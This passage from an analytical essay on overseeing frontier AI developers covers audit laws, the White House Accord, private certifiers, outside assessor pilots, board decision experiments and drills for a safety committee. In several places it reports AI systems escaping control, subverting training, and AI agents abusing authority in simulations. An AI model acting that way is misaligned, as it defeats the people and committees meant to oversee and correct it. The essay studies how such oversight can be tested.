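| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Outside evaluators for signatories; experts whom the Commission appoints |
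| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Disclosure of how a developer uses outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety plans and faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit |

OpenAI supports mandatory audits, at least in outline. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published in June, would require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their safety framework, internal controls and governance structures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set standards for separate technical assessments and certify the organisations that carry them out.

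CAISI would also test the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded CAISI would therefore check very little. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, so developers might face a federal audit requirement instead of Illinois's, and its strength would depend on Congress.

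Prosecutors can also get information from inside a developer. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI hasn't yet had a chance to dispute that number in court, and a plaintiff has reason to choose a large one. But a court can order a company to hand over messages and make employees testify, which no embedded assessor can do, although it generally does so long after the harm.

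### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

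The committee term would require little change at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have board committees concerned with safety. It could change more at Meta and xAI, although Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could replace directors who used a new committee too much.

The auditor term may already have had an effect its supporters didn't intend, because a weak common standard can make it easier for a company to drop a stronger promise of its own. ITPro quotes OpenAI presenting its embedded pilots as support for the accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. Four limited pilots fit easily within a promise of independent assessments but fall well short of employee-like access.

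### Licensed private certifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary. A developer that met a certifier's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

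Ball would have certifiers examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it keeps for internal use, because developers update their models almost weekly. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. He sees a benefit in trying different approaches at once, since nobody yet knows the best way to oversee a frontier developer.

One objection is that developers would shop for the most lenient certifier. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. The most important is probably the government's willingness to take away a careless certifier's licence.

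An example with invented numbers shows how willing the government would have to be to close lenient certifiers. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $40 million a year in fees and delays, a lenient one costs $5 million, and both give the same legal protection. The lenient one saves the developer $35 million a year. If losing the protection would cost the developer $500 million, the lenient certifier is the better bargain unless the chance that the government closes it in a given year is above 7 percent. Governments rarely close as many as one in 14 of the firms they license each year, so a developer could easily decide the risk is worth taking.

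Lenient certification could also leave the public worse off than no certification, because people harmed by misuse would lose a legal claim and gain little safety. Ball limits this damage by protecting developers only against claims about customers' misuse. The protection presumably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach, which no customer caused. OpenAI's federal plan rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, even though the company would benefit from them.

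California legislators have considered both halves of this idea. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a stronger defence if sued over injury or property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to register with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Complaints about a lenient auditor would then at least collect in one place, though registration wouldn't make an auditor competent. A state could go further and assign certifiers to developers, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one but would also remove most of the competition Ball wants.

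### What would count as failure

Unless the criteria for judging OpenAI's pilots are set before the reports appear, almost any result could look like success. A critical report could be taken as evidence that the assessors were independent, and a favourable one as evidence that the models were safe. The assessors' published terms allow some stricter tests.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
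| OpenAI refuses evidence that an agreed question depends on | Access failed, whatever the report concludes |
| Redactions or refused confirmations leave readers unable to judge a main finding | The public can't rely on the report, though the SSC might |
| An assessor reports a serious flaw, and OpenAI neither fixes it nor explains why | Nobody had a real duty to respond |
| A serious problem within an assessor's scope comes out later by another route | The assessor missed it or couldn't see it |
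| OpenAI ends or shrinks the programme after a critical report | Independence depended on good results |

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports in December that Nightingale's researchers think OpenAI's restrictions on access could prevent Apollo's pilot from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report could result from those restrictions, or from a question too hard for anyone to answer, which wouldn't be OpenAI's fault. Readers can tell the difference if Apollo lists the evidence it asked for and didn't get, so its right to explain the limits of its assessment matters more than it might appear.

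A clean report would be weaker evidence than a critical one. An assessor can miss a problem because of limited time, a restricted list of interviewees or a poor method, but it is unlikely to document a real flaw by accident. Time could be a serious constraint for Transluce. Mother Jones reports that the outsiders who investigated Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Transluce has more time, six weeks, but it also has "a large number" of transcripts to review.

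The four assessments may overlap enough to check their findings against each other. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, while Apollo asks whether training rewards subversion. If both examine the same models and only one finds a problem, OpenAI could learn which difference in method or access explains why.

The reports will also lag behind the models. Apollo's four months are slightly longer than the usual gap between major releases, so OpenAI may have moved on to another model by the time Apollo publishes. Apollo's findings could still affect that model if they reach the right people early. Transluce's follow-up is supposed to cover how test results inform release decisions, the part most relevant to governance.

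No assessor has the power to stop a release, so none of the pilots tests what would happen if an assessor wanted to stop one and management didn't. The SSC can stop a release, and its response to Transluce's unredacted findings could show whether outside evidence changes decisions at OpenAI, but only if the committee publishes it.

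## Drills and experiments that could test a governance structure

It would be better to test before a real dispute whether OpenAI's safety committee would stop a release, because by then it would be too late to fix a committee that couldn't. Nobody can run a randomized experiment that assigns trusts to some developers and safety committees to others. Even if someone could, there are so few developers and disasters are so rare that a difference might take decades to appear.

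Researchers can run smaller experiments by changing the conditions of a decision without changing the company. They could write several versions of a case about a release decision and randomly assign one to each of many small groups of experienced directors.

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Management's one-page summary | The testers' full report, with caveats |
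| Time | One day | One week |
| Presenter | The executive who wants to launch | The head of the testing team |
| Advice | None | An independent expert who has read the raw results |

Each case needs a right answer that the groups can find. For example, a model's scores might look safe until someone notices that the testers tried each question only once. Some cases should describe a safe model, because otherwise a group that always refused would get a perfect score.

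Suppose half the groups in this experiment reach the right answer without an expert and 70 percent do with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 93 groups with an expert and 93 without, or about 560 people in groups of three. The leading developers have far fewer directors than that, so directors of other companies would have to stand in for them. Researchers could test all four features with the same groups if they randomised each feature separately.

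### When each director knows part of the answer

In the closest existing experiment, *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 141 board members of Dutch nonprofit organisations worked in groups of three to choose between three candidates for a management job. Each person's information sheet made candidate B look worst, with three strengths and three weaknesses, while A and C each had four strengths and two weaknesses. But the three sheets contained different facts. A group that pooled them would find that B had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A and C each had four strengths and six weaknesses.

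Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose B. In a pre-test, eight board members who saw the complete profiles all picked B on their own, so the task wasn't hard for someone with all the facts. Of the 35 groups that began with a majority for one candidate, 29 chose that candidate. The groups were fairly confident in their decisions, but their confidence wasn't significantly related to whether they were right.

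An AI developer's board could easily end up in this position. One director might know that the testers ran out of time, another might have heard about odd messages between agents, and a third might know that a safeguard had failed once. Each director could think the model was probably fine, and the board might conclude the same.

The experiment gives little reason to hope that a single expert can change a board's mind. The three-member groups chose B in only two of the 16 cases where one member favoured it at the start, and in five of the seven where two did. These numbers are small, and nobody in the groups was known as the expert, whereas OpenAI's directors know that Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter specialise in AI safety.

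Coffeng and colleagues also tried two remedies. Some groups gave each member a candidate to argue for, and others filled in a table of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups with a remedy chose B, compared with five of the 21 without one, although members who used a remedy felt they had weighed the options better. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of about ten percentage points. The participants also had to work from memory and had only 15 minutes to decide, so a real board might do better.

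Giving every director the same information looks more promising. In the original experiment of this kind, published by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when all members had the same facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were split among them.

### When insiders want a particular answer

Everyone in the Dutch experiment had a reason to look for the best candidate, but *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003) studied boards whose insiders know the truth and may gain by hiding it. In its model and laboratory experiments, a majority of trustworthy "watchdogs" who knew nothing about the matter could steer the board to the best outcome for the institution, provided that insiders faced penalties, such as one for conflicting recommendations.

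A developer could copy this by asking its head of product and its head of safety testing for separate written recommendations and investigating any conflict between them. The arrangement would work less well if the chief executive controlled both people's careers and could make sure they agreed.

Suspicion of insiders can also lead a board to worse decisions. In the experiment in *Social norms for fairness and board voting behavior*, insiders tended to back a project whether it was good or bad. Independent directors with stronger norms of fairness approved fewer projects, especially when the insiders had a poor reputation. Whether this helped the board depended on the quality of the project.

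An independent expert might help directors tell good projects from bad ones. But in some voting experiments, committee members followed a shared expert's advice so closely that they disregarded what they knew themselves. A fair test of expert advice should therefore include some cases in which the expert is wrong.

### Boards made of language models

Experiments with language models are much cheaper than experiments with directors. Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that human experts and AI assessors rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality and use of facts, and that the AI board did better on almost all of them. According to the researchers' article, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the human boards lost focus and overlooked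 data, while the AI board was weaker at building trust.

These ratings measure how well a board discussed a problem, not whether its strategy would have worked. There was also only one AI board, and its members had no friendships, careers or shares at stake, which are a large part of why it is hard to refuse a chief executive.

Simulated executives have their own faults. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) had language models divide a company's resources while departments with different information gave them conflicting advice. The models sought consensus too much, made bold decisions without regard to context, and were inconsistent from one round to the next.

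*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) came closer to testing structure itself. The study gave AI agents roles such as treasury and parliament under three stylised systems of government, and a separate model judged whether they broke rules or abused their authority. When one Claude model filled the roles, governance failures occurred in 10 percent of runs under the system with collective oversight and 80 percent under one loosely modelled on the US federal government. Structure generally mattered more than the choice of model, but two of the six models had a failure in every run under all three systems. Judging from the percentages, most combinations of model and system had only about ten runs, so the figures are rough.

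It is also unclear how closely simulated discussions resemble human ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares AI agents with a real panel that debated South Korea's Shin-Kori nuclear reactors in 2017. It finds that three properties are separate: whether the discussion looks like a deliberation, whether the agents' views match the population's, and whether agents change their minds because of what others say. A convincing transcript is therefore poor evidence that real directors would reach the same decision. *AGORA* (2026), which simulates disputes over transit planning, aims only to show how much the outcome depends on the rules.

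A developer could use simulations in the same limited way. It could run a draft charter through a thousand simulated disputes, find that a tied vote lets management release the model, and fix that rule before testing the charter with people.

### Rehearsals for AI crises

Most public exercises on AI crises have participants act as a government. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the first federal tabletop exercise (a crisis rehearsed as a discussion) on AI security incidents with private companies. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts took part for four hours.

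RAND, a research organisation, has since run a series of two-hour exercises. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with about 50 participants in total, including current and former officials. The participants played the president's security advisers and first had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China if it had carried out the attack, but wanted its help if an AI had escaped.

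Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran three similar exercises, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Without agreed thresholds for a crisis, the officials spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Both problems could easily arise on a company's board. OpenAI has set a threshold of the kind these officials lacked, with a new rule that staff should pause work unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

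A few exercises have dealt more directly with AI developers. The scenario in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* involved a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, and in a simulation at Georgia Tech, faculty members represented organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours and that its creators couldn't make a much shorter version work, so a two-hour exercise may be limited in what it can cover.

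No public exercise or experiment seems to have tested an AI developer's own board. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Companies are discussing scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping an internal test, but NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes much of the planning as preparation for the public and political reaction. Neither report mentions directors taking part.

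### How regulators test banks and nuclear plants

RAND's exercises produce lists of problems and useful ideas, but nobody passes or fails. American regulators test banks and nuclear plants, and the results have consequences.

| | Bank stress test | Nuclear emergency exercise | RAND's AI exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario | The Federal Reserve | Usually the plant's operator, with advance review by the regulator | RAND |
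| Who grades it | The Federal Reserve, with its own models and the bank's data | The operator first, then federal inspectors | Nobody; analysts summarise the discussion |
| What follows a poor result | A higher capital requirement, with limits on dividends and bonuses for a bank that doesn't meet it | Repairs to the plan, more inspections and, in serious cases, a possible shutdown | Recommendations |

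The Federal Reserve's bank stress test has the more independent grader, but it mainly tests a balance sheet. The Fed calculates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the bank's directors don't have to decide anything during the test. In 2014 the Fed also judged how well banks planned, and it rejected Citigroup's capital plan even though the bank had enough capital to pass. Judging a bank's planning is closer to what an AI developer needs than calculating its losses.

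Nuclear emergency exercises test the plant's operators, who must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear signs and notify state and local authorities within the next 15. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often they do both correctly and on time, and a plant whose rate falls below 90 percent can expect more inspections. A developer could adopt a similar measure for warnings to its board, but it should let an outsider write the scenarios, because a company that writes its own can avoid testing its weak points.

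### What 20 drills would show

Suppose a developer tells staff that drills will happen during the year, but not when. In each drill, a tester plants a serious warning among the ordinary results, and an observer records when it reaches the safety committee. The warning arrives on time in 17 of 20 drills.

The success rate is 85 percent (17 of 20), but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. If the true rate were 62 percent, 17 or more successes would happen only about 2.5 percent of the time, and 17 or fewer would be about as unlikely if it were 97 percent. The committee therefore can't tell whether it would miss more than a third of serious warnings or only one in 30.

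Even 20 successes in 20 drills would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. At that rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.86^20, or about 5 percent. With the same bound, it would take 59 drills without a failure to rule out a rate above 5 percent, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1 percent.

These calculations assume that the drills are independent and equally difficult. If all three late warnings arrived at a weekend, that pattern would be more useful than the percentage, because the company could fix its weekend cover straight away. The drills also test only the route that warnings take. Real warnings may look as harmless as the agents' first messages did in May 2026, so some of the planted evidence should be ambiguous.

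### A plan for testing a developer's board

OpenAI is the easiest example to use because its safety committee has a documented power to halt a release. An outside grader would write the scenarios, keep a sealed list of the drills and collect the time records directly. Delaware's attorney general, whom OpenAI must already notify of significant governance changes, could approve the grader so that management wouldn't choose its own.

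*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests varying cyber crisis scenarios by whether anyone intended the harm, whether the dangerous capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted alone or with human approval. The eight possible combinations should be enough to stop staff from memorising one script.

Sixteen of the 20 drills could end when a committee member confirmed that the warning had arrived. The other four could continue to a mock decision, two of them about models that the company's written policy would hold back and two about models safe enough to release. Before the first drill, OpenAI and the grader would publish predictions like these:

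| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| At least 18 of 20 warnings reach the committee within 24 hours, with the testers' caveats intact | 17 or fewer |
| The committee halts both unsafe models | It lets either one through |
| It approves both safe models | It blocks either one |
| Management carries out each halt within an hour | It argues, delays or looks for an exception |

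The pass mark of 18 is a compromise. A route that works 95 percent of the time would have about a 92 percent chance of passing, but one that works only 80 percent of the time would still have about a 20 percent chance. A higher mark would fail more good routes, so it is better to run more drills the following year and combine the results.

The grader would publish the counts on a fixed date, whatever they were, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. If the committee failed, OpenAI would have a set time to correct the problem and repeat the test with new scenarios. OpenAI could also promise in advance not to release a more capable model until the committee passed. None of the American state laws discussed earlier appears to require such drills, so a developer would have to run them voluntarily.

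### "It's only a drill"

The main objection to drills is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Most would probably be more careful, which makes a failure more informative than a success. A committee that misses a warning in a month when it expects a drill is unlikely to do better in an ordinary month. But some people may take a drill less seriously than a real warning, so the grader should ask those involved in each failure whether they thought the warning was real.

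Keeping the dates secret helps, but staff may then mistake a real emergency for a drill. If a company runs 20 drills a year and has two real emergencies, someone who assumes every warning is a drill will be right 91 percent of the time. Staff therefore need a strict rule to treat every warning as real until the grader ends the exercise. The grader also has to step in before anyone does something irreversible, such as deleting a model or alerting the public.

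No drill can reproduce the pressure of a real dispute. OpenAI's directors could not have rehearsed the pressure they faced in 2023, when almost the whole staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. But a tabletop exercise might have made them ask who would speak to employees and what the board would do if Microsoft offered those employees jobs.

Auditors can partly check whether drills reflect normal behavior by comparing planted warnings with real ones from the same year. If planted warnings reach the committee in three hours and real ones take three days, the drills are mostly measuring how people behave when they expect a test.
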